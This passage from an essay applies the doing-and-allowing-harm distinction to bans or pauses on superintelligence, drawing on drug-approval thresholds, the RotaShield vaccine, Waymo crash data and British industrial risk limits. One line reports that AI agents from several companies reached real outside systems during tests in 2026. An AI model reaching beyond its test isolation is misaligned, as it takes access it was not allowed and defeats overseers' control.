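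Samuel Rickless has argued that in cases like the burning building, we mistake allowing a death for killing because the enemy acts from malice. Woollard tests this with a pair of cases in which the motive is the same. A private citizen needs a net to catch his wife, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. Woollard thinks that if he takes his own net from under the jumper, he merely allows the jumper to die, which is permissible. If the net belongs to the jumper, she thinks that taking it does harm and is impermissible. Governments don't own the companies' computers, just as the man doesn't own the net in the second case, so good motives would not be enough to make a ban a case of allowing harm.

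The parallel is imperfect. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban would be like stopping someone from putting up a net rather than removing one already in place. The patients also do not own the system that might have cured them. Philosophers disagree about the net cases too. The table gives the main views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes and how each would most naturally apply to a ban.

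| Philosopher | Removing a barrier to harm | A ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn, Bennett | Always does harm | Does harm |
| Rickless, and Foot as most people read her | Only allows harm, if a threat already exists | Allows harm |
| McMahan | Allows harm only if the remover provided the barrier, and it needs more from him or isn't yet working | Does harm, because companies would provide the cures |
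| Matthew Hanser | Prevents people from being saved, which is worse than allowing if the resources aren't the agent's | Worse than allowing |
| Timothy Hall | Denies people a resource, and depends largely on who has a right to it | Depends on the companies' rights |
| Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland | Enables harm, which is harder to justify than allowing it and easier than doing it | Between doing and allowing |

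Hall's view gives a government the most discretion, because a government can partly decide who has a right to what. Hosein points out that rights against bodily harm plausibly exist whatever a state decides, whereas many people think that states create property rights. If states do create property rights, a company's right to fill a warehouse with chips and train any model it likes is weaker than a bystander's right not to be killed.

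On most of the other views, a ban is harder to justify than a voluntary pause, sometimes much harder. A government that permits building and fails to prevent a catastrophe has only allowed the developers to kill people. If banning counts as doing harm, the extra weight therefore applies to the deaths from disease instead. In the earlier calculation, a year's delay had to lower the risk of universal death by about 0.76 percentage points if all deaths counted equally. The figure was only 0.076 points for a developer with a harm weight of 10, but it would be 7.6 points for a government with the same weight if its ban did the harm. On Barry and Øverland's view, with a weight of 3 for enabling harm, it would be about 2.3 points.

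The doctrine of doing and allowing harm that implies developers should stop could also imply that governments should not make them stop. A supporter of a ban has to show why this conclusion is wrong.

### Stopping a rescue that endangers bystanders

The lifeguard endangers nobody, but Foot's rescuers are about to drive over the man trapped on the road. If a police officer blocks their way, the officer stops a rescue, and five people drown instead of one dying. Yet hardly anyone who accepts Foot's verdict would say that the officer murdered the five. The rescuers had no right to save them by crushing someone else, so the five had no right to be saved that way.

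Hosein supports this reasoning with an argument he uses for another purpose. A bodyguard can promise to take a punch for you because her body is hers to risk, but she can't promise to break a stranger's leg to save you, because nobody has given her any rights over it. AI companies likewise can't give patients a right to a cure that endangers everyone else, so patients lose nothing they had a right to when a government blocks that cure.

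The same seems true when the danger to bystanders is uncertain. The police may take the keys from a drunk ambulance driver to protect pedestrians, who haven't agreed to the risk, even if no other driver is available and the patient could die. It makes little difference that the driver would probably reach the hospital without hitting anyone.

On this view, whether a legal ban is justified depends on whether building is wrong. If a developer with a harm weight of 10 may not take a risk, the government may enforce that limit on behalf of the people at risk, and the 0.076 points that would justify a developer's pause would also justify a ban. If the benefits are large enough to make building permissible, a ban blocks a permissible rescue, and the government is again like the man holding the lifeguard. Someone who holds the middle position therefore cannot approve of a developer's gamble and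 then treat a ban on it as a mere failure to help.

The defence also covers only the stopping of dangerous systems. A ban on every large AI system would probably stop some that could design drugs but could not take over anything. If people died for lack of those drugs, the government could not defend itself by saying that the rescue was wrongful. It would be like an officer who closed the whole coast road because one driver had threatened to run a man over. A voluntary pause avoids this problem because a company that stops too much work still only withdraws its own help.

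### Sunstein and Vermeule on government choices

Sunstein and his fellow legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argue that the distinction between doing and allowing has no moral significance for governments, even if it matters for private people. Their example, which Hosein reports, is capital punishment. Suppose each execution deters 18 murders. A state acts whether it chooses a set of policies that includes prison sentences and a ban on murder, or the same policies with the death penalty added. If it knowingly chooses the policies without the death penalty, more people will die, and Sunstein and Vermeule think it is as involved in those deaths as it would be in an execution.

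A government deciding about AI also has to choose between a set of laws that permits companies to build superintelligence and governs their contracts, patents and power supply, and one that forbids it. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, it should just compare how many people would die under each, as the outcome-based position recommends. That would remove the asymmetry from public policy, but a ban could still be justified. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.76 points, which is easier to achieve than the 7.6 points needed if the ban counted as doing harm.

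One argument for their view, from Sunstein and Stephen Holmes, is that governments have to act even to avoid harming people. Hosein answers it with the case of wrongful convictions described earlier, and with a driver who has accidentally mounted the pavement and must turn the wheel to avoid a pedestrian. The driver has to act to avoid killing her, but he would still be killing her if he failed to turn. A government that runs its own AI laboratory may likewise need many inspectors to keep it safe, but a catastrophe there would still be the government's doing.

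### Hosein on involvement and authorisation

Hosein replies to the argument about the two sets of policies that people object to executions because the state does something terrible to particular people, and that the number of things the state does is irrelevant. Fewer people would have died if Foot's rescuers had driven over the man, but rescuers who stop have not killed the five. Likewise, the state has not killed people merely because fewer would have died if it had chosen differently.

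Hosein also considers a broader version of the argument, that governments share responsibility for every killing because they affect so much of life. For example, a tax on cigarettes causes some people to change jobs or move to another city, and a few of them will meet a murderer as a result. Hosein answers that churches, banks and sports clubs also affect who gets killed, and nobody treats their decisions as lesser forms of murder. He says their responsibility depends on whether they encouraged the killer or supplied the weapon.

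Hosein accepts that a state's inaction is sometimes more closely linked to the harm. A state that decides not to require seat belts can foresee many extra deaths. He thinks it is still less responsible than if it had killed those people, partly because they could have worn seat belts anyway. This reason helps a government that permits superintelligence much less, because nobody can take a similar precaution against a rogue AI. The government would have to rely entirely on the developers' choice to build it.

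Hosein also holds that a state does not authorise something merely by failing to forbid it, especially when it holds back out of respect for people's rights. A government that leaves AI alone because it values freedom of research has therefore not authorised the danger. But a government that inspects a system, licenses its release and lends the company a power station has, by Hosein's own standard for accomplices, encouraged the developer and provided the means. If the system killed people, that government would be taking part in the harm. It also could not describe withdrawing its support as blocking a rescue, since the support was its own.

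### The state's duty to protect

A government has duties to its citizens that a stranger does not have, and Sunstein and Vermeule think this makes failing to help them morally equivalent to harming them. Hosein borrows a reply from Michael Moore, who describes a father in Oklahoma who poisoned his eight-year-old son's Halloween sweets for the insurance money. If the boy's mother, who knew nothing of the plan, had found him dying and withheld an antidote because she had insured him too, Moore thinks the father would still be more to blame, even though she had as strong a duty to protect her son as any parent.

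Hosein adds that a duty to protect someone includes a duty not to hurt them. A bodyguard fails her employer if she lets someone punch him, and also if she punches him herself. A government's special duty to its citizens therefore strengthens both their claim to a cure and their claim not to die in an experiment, and he sees no reason why the balance between the two should change. A duty to some people also cannot expand what a government may do to others. The United States may owe more to American cancer patients than to Kenyans, but that would not entitle it to build a system that might kill Kenyans.

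The duty to protect gives some support to the case for a ban. Hosein observes that almost everyone thinks a state should protect people from murderers, while somewhat fewer think it must also prevent deaths from famine or poor sanitation. If protection from other people is the more basic duty, a government has a stronger reason to act against dangerous developers than to speed up medical research, even though failing to do either would only allow harm. But this is a claim about what states are for, and someone who expects a state to fight disease as hard as crime will not accept it.

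### Patients whose hands the state ties

Hosein constructs for his opponents the objection that most closely fits an AI ban. Someone is coming at you with a baseball bat, and you could fend him off with a cricket bat, but I tie your hands. I have not broken your legs myself, but I seem complicit. States also prevent people from protecting themselves or others. For example, they forbid a mother to snatch her child back from an abusive father, and sometimes the authorities then arrive too late. A dying patient who would gladly take her chances with a superintelligence could say that a ban likewise prevents her from trying to save herself.

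The first of Hosein's two replies is that complicity strengthens a duty to help without making it equal to the duty not to harm. If I gave a villain the harpoon that sank the five people's raft, I have an especially strong obligation to save them, but I still may not run over the man on the road to reach them. So even a government that had wronged patients by its ban may not make up for it by building a dangerous system for them.

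The second reply is that a state doesn't wrong people by restricting them when it restricts everyone fairly for a benefit they all share. Laws against vigilantes leave each citizen safer on the whole, so a citizen who is harmed because of them has been unlucky but not wronged. This defence of a ban on superintelligence works fairly well for most people, who give up a chance of longer life but avoid a chance of early death. It works badly for the dying patient, because if she has six months to live and the catastrophe would be ten years away, the ban doesn't protect her.

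Hosein considers whether a state that restricts people takes on a greater duty to look after them, as it must feed and protect its prisoners. He denies that this would make failing to help as bad as harming. Such a duty could still mean that a government that bans superintelligence owes patients more than it did before, such as money for ordinary medical research or permission to use AI systems too limited to threaten anyone. A company that pauses voluntarily does not take on this extra duty, because it restricts nobody else.

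## Whether the stricter standard leads to worse outcomes

A halt could be fair to everyone and still lead to more deaths than it prevented. Suppose a water company can add a chemical to a city's supply that would each year prevent 10 deaths from infection but fatally poison 3 people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who counts all deaths equally would add it. With a harm weight of 5, each death the company causes counts as much as 5 deaths it fails to prevent. The 3 poisonings then count as 15 deaths, so the company may not add the chemical, and 10 people die each year instead of 3.

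In general, if an act kills *a* people and saves *b*, a rule with a harm weight of k forbids it at a net cost in lives whenever

a < b < k · a

Suppose an act would kill *a* people and save *b*, and a rule gives each death caused k times the weight of a death allowed, where k is above 1. The rule disagrees with a plain count of deaths only when *b* is between *a* and k · a, where it forbids the act and the plain count permits it. For example, a weight of 1.1 forbids killing 100 people to save 105. On the strict position, which forbids the act however many people it would save, this range has no upper limit. The same holds for expected deaths, so any rule that gives more weight to deaths caused than to deaths allowed will sometimes require the option with more expected deaths.

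This doesn't refute the doctrine of doing and allowing. Anyone who agrees with Foot that the rescuers must not run over the man on the road to reach the five has already accepted that five people will die instead of one. But that is easier to accept in a single story than in a policy that governs thousands of decisions. How many lives are lost under such a policy depends on how often it rules out actions that would do more good than harm.

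### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new drug that doesn't work (a Type I error), in which case patients suffer the side effects for nothing, or reject one that does work (a Type II error). The usual practice is to limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease, and then to recruit enough patients to have about an 80% chance of recognising a drug that works. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market advocacy group FEE, argues that this makes the agency far too cautious, and that newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug while people who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard".

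Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the limit should be if the agency wanted only to minimise the total harm to patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title:

1. They scored the harm from a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. The figure comes from national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment.
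2. They scored the harm from rejecting a working drug by the severity of the disease. This is the number of deaths plus the years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who have the disease or have died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
3. They multiplied both scores by the number of patients, and added the harm done by the trial itself. Some participants take a useless drug, and each extra participant delays a working drug for everybody else.
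4. They assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working, and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

It follows from their formulas that the agency should approve a drug whenever

(chance of these results if it works) / (chance of these results if it doesn't) > (harm from approving a useless drug) / (harm from rejecting a working one)

For pancreatic cancer, the right-hand side is 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1. The agency should therefore approve a drug unless the results are more than ten times as likely to come from a useless drug as from a working one. The table gives some of the best limits in the working paper.

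| Disease | Severity | Best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

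In the published version, the best limit is 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. So the usual standard is much too strict for the deadliest diseases, but it was too lenient for 5 of the 25 diseases in the working paper: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All 25 diseases are leading causes of early death. The standard would probably be too lenient more often for mild illnesses, where side effects can easily be worse than the disease.

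Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a 2.5% limit would suit a disease with 15,000 to 25,000 patients and a severity of 0.02 to 0.04. Pancreatic cancer has about 23,000 patients but is roughly 18 to 35 times as severe. In their model, giving side effects a harm weight of k has the same effect as dividing the severity of the disease by k. Applying the 2.5% limit to pancreatic cancer therefore amounts to using a harm weight of roughly 18 to 35.

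One weakness of the model is that its best limit depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If drugs for pancreatic cancer had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Another weakness is that the model counts the whole severity of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, as though the drug were a cure, even though it assumes only a modest effect on patients. If the drug relieved a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, the best limit would fall to around 4%. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of this research, says the basic idea is over 60 years old but drug developers have only recently begun to use it.

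The FDA is also less strict in practice than the 2.5% figure suggests. According to UCSF's *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking*, two-thirds of the cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2019 relied on surrogate endpoints, such as a shrinking tumour, which stand in for what patients care about. Researchers have since shown that a third of those drugs help people live longer or better, but the rest have no proven benefit. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the agency's latest draft guidance lets some trials depart from the usual error rate if the agency and the company agree.

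### The RotaShield vaccine

Vaccines are closer to the classic cases of doing harm, because their side effects can injure healthy children. In 1998 the drug company Wyeth launched RotaShield in the United States. It was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) reports that rotavirus killed about 500,000 infants and young children a year in Africa and Asia, but only 20 to 60 in the United States.

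Within a year, there were 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction that is occasionally fatal. An early estimate of the risk was one in 2,500 infants, but about a year later the best estimate was one in 10,000, according to MIT Technology Review. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in 1999. Roughly 4 million babies are born in the United States each year, so at a risk of one in 10,000, vaccinating all of them would cause about 400 obstructions, most of them treatable, and prevent at most 60 deaths. Bhan and Green consider the withdrawal prudent in the United States.

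The balance was very different in Africa and Asia. Suppose that 100 million infants there had received the vaccine each year, and that it had prevented half of the deaths from rotavirus. It would have saved 250,000 lives and caused 10,000 obstructions. Even if every obstruction had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved 25 children for each one it killed. Someone with a harm weight of 10 should have approved it, and only a weight above 25 would have ruled it out.

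Trials in Africa and Asia nevertheless stopped at about the time of the withdrawal. Bhan and Green write that the failure to test the vaccine further and use it in poor countries "may have cost millions of lives". That is possible, but it assumes that the vaccine would have worked well and spread quickly. *WHO policy development processes for a new vaccine* notes that there was then little evidence that the available dose worked in developing countries. The United States licensed two newer vaccines in 2006 and 2008, yet by July 2011 no low-income country had added either to its immunisation programme. If RotaShield had spread as slowly, many of the same children would still have died.

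Later studies suggest that the benefits of vaccination far outweigh the risks. The makers of the two newer vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants and found no increase in intussusception. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that later monitoring in several richer countries found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, while data from seven African countries showed no significant increase. Bhan and Green cite studies in Mexico and Brazil that linked one of the vaccines to about one case per 51,000 to 68,000 infants and credited it with preventing 1,300 deaths and 80,000 hospital stays. According to a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial on those studies, RotaShield's benefits would probably have outweighed its risks too.

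Besides treating harm from a vaccine as worse than harm from a virus, the American officials wanted to preserve public confidence in vaccination during several unrelated scares, according to *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with former officials. This is a concern about outcomes, since parents who lose trust in one vaccine may refuse others. The officials foresaw the effect on other countries but did not intend it. The bioethicist Charles Weijer called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard there, according to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. RotaShield is stronger evidence against using one standard everywhere than against giving extra weight to harm, because a moderate harm weight would have permitted the vaccine where children most needed it.

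### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented AI case. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They found that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting.

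A harm weight can lead to a policy of waiting. Suppose a company's self-driving cars would kill some people and spare others whom human drivers would have killed, and the company only allows the deaths that human drivers cause. If it gives each death its cars cause k times the weight of a death it allows, its cars must cause less than 1/k as many deaths as human drivers would. A weight of 4 means waiting for cars that are 75% safer, and a weight of 10 means waiting for cars that are 90% safer. If RAND's projection was right, even these modest weights would have led to many more deaths.

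In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the crash reports that self-driving car companies had to file with the US government from July 2021 to December 2024. The companies reported even trivial scrapes, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles without a human driver. Per mile, they had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

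According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles up to June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Critics reply that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people in old cars, so some of the advantage may come from automatic braking.

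If deaths fell as much as injuries, Waymo's cars would be safe enough for someone with a harm weight of 5 but not for someone with a weight of 10. Nobody knows yet whether deaths have fallen that much. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and 35,200 people died on their roads in 2015. At that rate, human drivers covering 271 million miles would be involved in about three deaths, so even if Waymo's cars were involved in none over that distance, it could be partly luck.

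Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that ended whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

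These closures may not have caused any deaths. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't tell how often those competitors' cars crash per mile. Waymo's record is a good reason to let its cars onto the road, but it doesn't show that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. Delays also have causes other than strict safety standards. Infobae reports that some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to admit Waymo because officials worry about disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs.

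### Strict rules as a correction for bad estimates

In the examples so far, people outside the company could check the danger against trial results, death statistics or crash reports. When they can't, someone who cares only about outcomes may have good reason to support a strict rule. The rule may save lives when the people making the decisions are biased or lack information, even if a perfectly informed and impartial person wouldn't need it. Rule consequentialists, who judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, defend many ordinary prohibitions in this way.

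Suppose a company can launch a product that will save 100 lives, but its managers stand to profit and underestimate the deaths it will cause by a factor of five. If they launch whenever their estimate is below 100, they may launch a product that kills almost 500 people. If they must first multiply their estimate by five, they will launch only when the true number is below 100, as an impartial person who counted all deaths equally would. The rule only corrects the managers' bias, even though it resembles giving deaths caused five times the weight of lives saved.

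A strict rule can also change which products companies put forward. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that if the FDA's limit on the chance of approving a useless drug is too loose, companies will profit from testing drugs they expect to be useless. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) considers a useless drug that costs $200 million to test and earns $800 million if the FDA approves it. With a limit of 27.9%, a company could expect to earn about $223 million from testing the drug, more than the trial costs. With a limit of 2.5%, it could expect only $20 million and would have no reason to run the trial. Isakov and colleagues' best limit for pancreatic cancer assumes that half of new drugs work. If a looser limit attracted many useless drugs, that assumption would be wrong and the best limit would be stricter.

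Even without any bias, competition makes mistakes more likely. Suppose ten AI companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If a stricter standard of proof cut each company's chance to 1%, that chance would fall to about 10%. The stricter standard would also stop some safe systems, but someone who cares only about outcomes might well accept that when one mistake could kill everyone.

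This matters for AI because developers profit from going ahead and nobody has reliable estimates of the danger. Some direct evidence about their judgement comes from 2026, when agents from more than one leading AI company reached real outside systems during tests. Engineers can check beforehand whether a test is isolated. If a company gets that wrong, it is hard to trust its view of how a superintelligence would behave.

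Regulators can be biased too, but usually toward overstating risk. If the article on the "invisible graveyard" is right, officials worry more about deaths that people will blame on them than about deaths nobody will notice. The early estimate of RotaShield's risk was four times the later one, so applying a harm weight of 5 to it would have exaggerated the danger twentyfold. The outcome-based position therefore supports giving extra weight to developers' risk estimates but not to an impartial body's, and scaling down estimates from officials who overstate a danger.

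### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The history of drugs and cars seems to support releasing a new technology as soon as it is better than what we have, but this policy works best when people can correct their mistakes. Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of being dangerous and killing 10,000 people a year, and otherwise saves 500 people a year. If regulators would notice the danger and withdraw the product after a year, releasing it causes 1,000 expected deaths in the first year only and saves an expected 450 lives every year, so by the end of the third year it has saved more lives than it has taken, in expectation. If nobody could ever withdraw it, it would cause 1,000 expected deaths every year, and the expected lives saved would never catch up.

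RotaShield was a correctable mistake of this kind. Doctors noticed the obstructions, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in little more than a year. If a superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to report the problem or fix it. Nor could anyone measure the risk in advance as the IIHS measured Waymo's, because nobody can launch a superintelligence millions of times to see how often it causes extinction. Even for fatal crashes, which happen on American roads every day, Waymo's 271 million miles still provide too little evidence.

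The lessons from drugs and cars apply fairly well to AI systems whose failures would be limited, such as a program that designs drugs or reads scans. A developer can try these systems on a small scale, compare them with what doctors do now and withdraw them if they perform badly, so a very strict rule is likely to lead to more deaths. The lessons apply much less well to a system that could take over the world.

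Some of the losses from waiting are irreversible too. A child who died of rotavirus in 2003 could not benefit from the vaccine licensed in 2006, and a war that superintelligence might have prevented could also end in extinction. A society that waits can usually still launch later, though wolajacy thinks a pause in AI would probably be permanent. Irreversibility also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. In Bostrom's model, extinction is final, but large risks are still acceptable because the assumed benefits are so great.

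This defence of strict rules gives no independent weight to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If an impartial body could estimate both dangers accurately, there would be no bias to correct, and one fewer expected death would again be enough to justify a launch. By the same reasoning, if a company lobbied for a ban to keep out competitors, its estimates of the danger would deserve as much suspicion as a developer's estimates of safety. The defence also fails to account for the complaint of the man on the road, since the rescuers who drive over him have counted the lives correctly.

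Someone who accepts both reasons for strictness could apply both weights, as long as they don't overlap. If she thinks that killing is 3 times as bad as letting die, and that developers underestimate their risks by a factor of 5, she should multiply their estimates by 15. But if the 3 reflects how she feels about companies gambling with other people's lives, it may already include her distrust of the companies, and she would be counting that distrust twice.

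## Whether risk limits for AI may contain the asymmetry

A person may decide for herself that killing is worse than letting die, but a government that writes this view into a limit on AI risk imposes it on everyone, including patients who reject it and may die waiting for a cure. Regulators of dangerous industries have faced a similar problem for decades. Some of their limits are already stricter for certain risks than for others of the same size, but often for reasons that have little to do with the doctrine of doing and allowing.

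### British limits on industrial risk

In 1986 a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, Sizewell B, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to tolerate. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and another inquiry. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later applied the same approach to other hazards. The table gives the main figures from the two documents.

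| Risk | Highest tolerable chance per year | Reason or origin |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept |
| Death of a member of the public, from any large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 | The public cannot choose whether to be exposed |
| Death of a member of the public, from a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 | New stations can broadly achieve it |
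| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Ministers judged the risk from a group of plants at Canvey Island just tolerable |
| A freak tide overtopping the Thames Barrier | 1 in 1,000 | The specification for the barrier |

Even when a risk is below the limit, operators must keep reducing it until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually stops asking for improvements only when a person's chance of death is about one in a million a year. Above the limit, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In practice the limits rarely stop an activity, because most British industries are much safer than the limits require.

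### Choice, cost and who creates the danger

The doctrine of doing and allowing can't explain the tenfold gap between workers and the public, even though the gap looks like stricter treatment of imposed risk. If radiation from a power station kills a worker and a neighbour, the operator has harmed both. HSE explains the public's greater protection by saying that workers know about the risk and have some choice about it, whereas the public has no choice and includes people especially susceptible to radiation.

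People accept much greater risks when they choose them. The engineer Chauncey Starr drew attention to this in 1969. In HSE's example, someone who spends five hours every weekend climbing rocks solo has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, a hundred times the limit for people living near a factory. According to Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), Dutch rules protect the public cautiously by limiting the risk at a location as if somebody were always there, although most people come and go. Primatech considers this appropriate because the public does not take the risk voluntarily.

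The distinction between chosen and unchosen risks implies that developers may take greater risks with their own lives than with other people's. However, it cannot justify a stricter limit on risks from AI than on risks from disease, because both AI and diseases such as cancer endanger people who did not agree to the risk.

The figures for flooding and industry seem to fit the asymmetry better. The Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a catastrophic flood below 1 in 1,000 a year, while safety improvements at Canvey Island brought the chance of a major accident down to about 1 in 5,000. HSE treats both as risks that society has little choice but to accept, and suggests that people might reasonably demand greater safety from nuclear power, because the country can decide not to have it. HSE doesn't conclude, as a supporter of the asymmetry might, that Britain limits industrial risks more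 strictly than natural ones.

Humanity can choose whether to build superintelligence, but not whether to grow old. Yet someone who cares only about outcomes can also accept stricter limits on optional hazards, because refusing them often sacrifices less than other ways of staying safe. HSE, for example, is stricter about proposed homes near chemical plants than about existing ones because refusing planning permission costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can be expensive. If superintelligence would cure fatal diseases, refusing it would mean giving up those cures, so this reason for a strict limit would be much weaker.

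Only one of HSE's observations comes close to the doctrine. HSE notes that people are wary of other people's activities that add to the risks they can't avoid or have chosen, and that they demand very low levels for these extra risks. The limit for a single industrial plant is a hundredth of a British person's chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. The attitude is evidence that many people would support the asymmetry, though HSE reports it without trying to show that it is right.

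### Four ways to write the asymmetry into a rule

A government could include the asymmetry in a tolerance criterion by setting a ceiling on imposed risk, giving extra weight to imposed harm, requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe, or setting a separate, looser limit for background risk. These rules would lead to different decisions, especially when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm.

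A ceiling on risk that no benefit can lift best fits the strict position. Suppose a government forbids any AI project that carries more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone. A developer whose project carries a 1 in 1,000 chance may not go ahead, even if the project would also cure cancer. The ceiling might still be too high. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 820,000 expected deaths a year. That risk would also technically satisfy the British limits for both individual deaths and accidents that kill 50 or more people. Those limits were not meant for human extinction, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns that the second applies directly only to major industrial installations.

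Like any limit on probability, the ceiling doesn't help when estimates of the danger vary too widely. One way to avoid this problem is to limit AI's abilities instead, which doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction, though someone still has to judge which abilities are too dangerous. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which regulators or companies could raise as safety techniques improve.

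A risk limit can also be based only on the worst outcome. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Halting AI could also end in extinction, so a rule against risking such consequences would forbid every option unless it covered only the harm that people impose.

A regulator could give imposed harm extra weight by multiplying the expected deaths from AI by k, as in the formula for the middle position, and permitting a project only if its benefits were larger than the result. British safety law already does something similar. The regulator can require operators to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the deaths it would prevent. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit,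 a factory would have to spend up to £3 million to prevent one expected death, even though a hospital might have saved three patients with the same money.

A regulator needs even more information to apply a weight than to apply a ceiling, because it must also know how likely AI is to save people and how many it would save. A weight could still settle easy cases, such as a medical program whose benefits were more than ten times the highest estimate of its harms.

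**A rule can place the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.** A developer then may not proceed until it has shown that its system is safe enough. It would usually do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years.

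A rule that requires developers to show that their systems are acceptably safe can be applied even when nobody knows the probability of harm, because a developer who cannot make a convincing case has to stop. But somebody must still decide what "acceptably safe" means. A government could instead require people who want a halt to show that it would not lead to too many deaths. The asymmetry between doing and allowing harm is a reason to put the burden on the developer, who creates the danger. Someone who cares only about outcomes might also put it there, because the developer knows most about its own system.

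A government could set a separate, looser limit for background risk. Suppose it limits each person's risk of death from AI to 1 in 10,000 a year, but has to act against a background risk only when it exceeds 1 in 1,000. If a pandemic had a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing each person every year, the government would not have to act, although the danger would be five times the limit for AI. Under this rule, unlike the others, the government states how much background risk it is prepared to leave in place.

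The two limits can conflict. The average background chance of death is already about 1 in 100, so the government would have to act against disease, and the most effective action might be to build an AI system that exceeded the stricter limit. The government would then need a rule for which limit takes priority. The limits also differ in how easily they can be applied. The looser limit would be easy to apply to ordinary illness, because death records show how often people die of heart disease. Neither limit would be easy to apply to AI takeovers or to pandemics worse than any in history, because there are no such records for them.

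A government can combine these rules. HSE uses a ceiling for the worst risks and compares costs with benefits below it. An AI regulator could likewise require a safety case first, then apply a weight only to projects with usable estimates.

### What AI rules require now

AI has nothing comparable to the British figures. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most efforts to manage AI's risks are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. It calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

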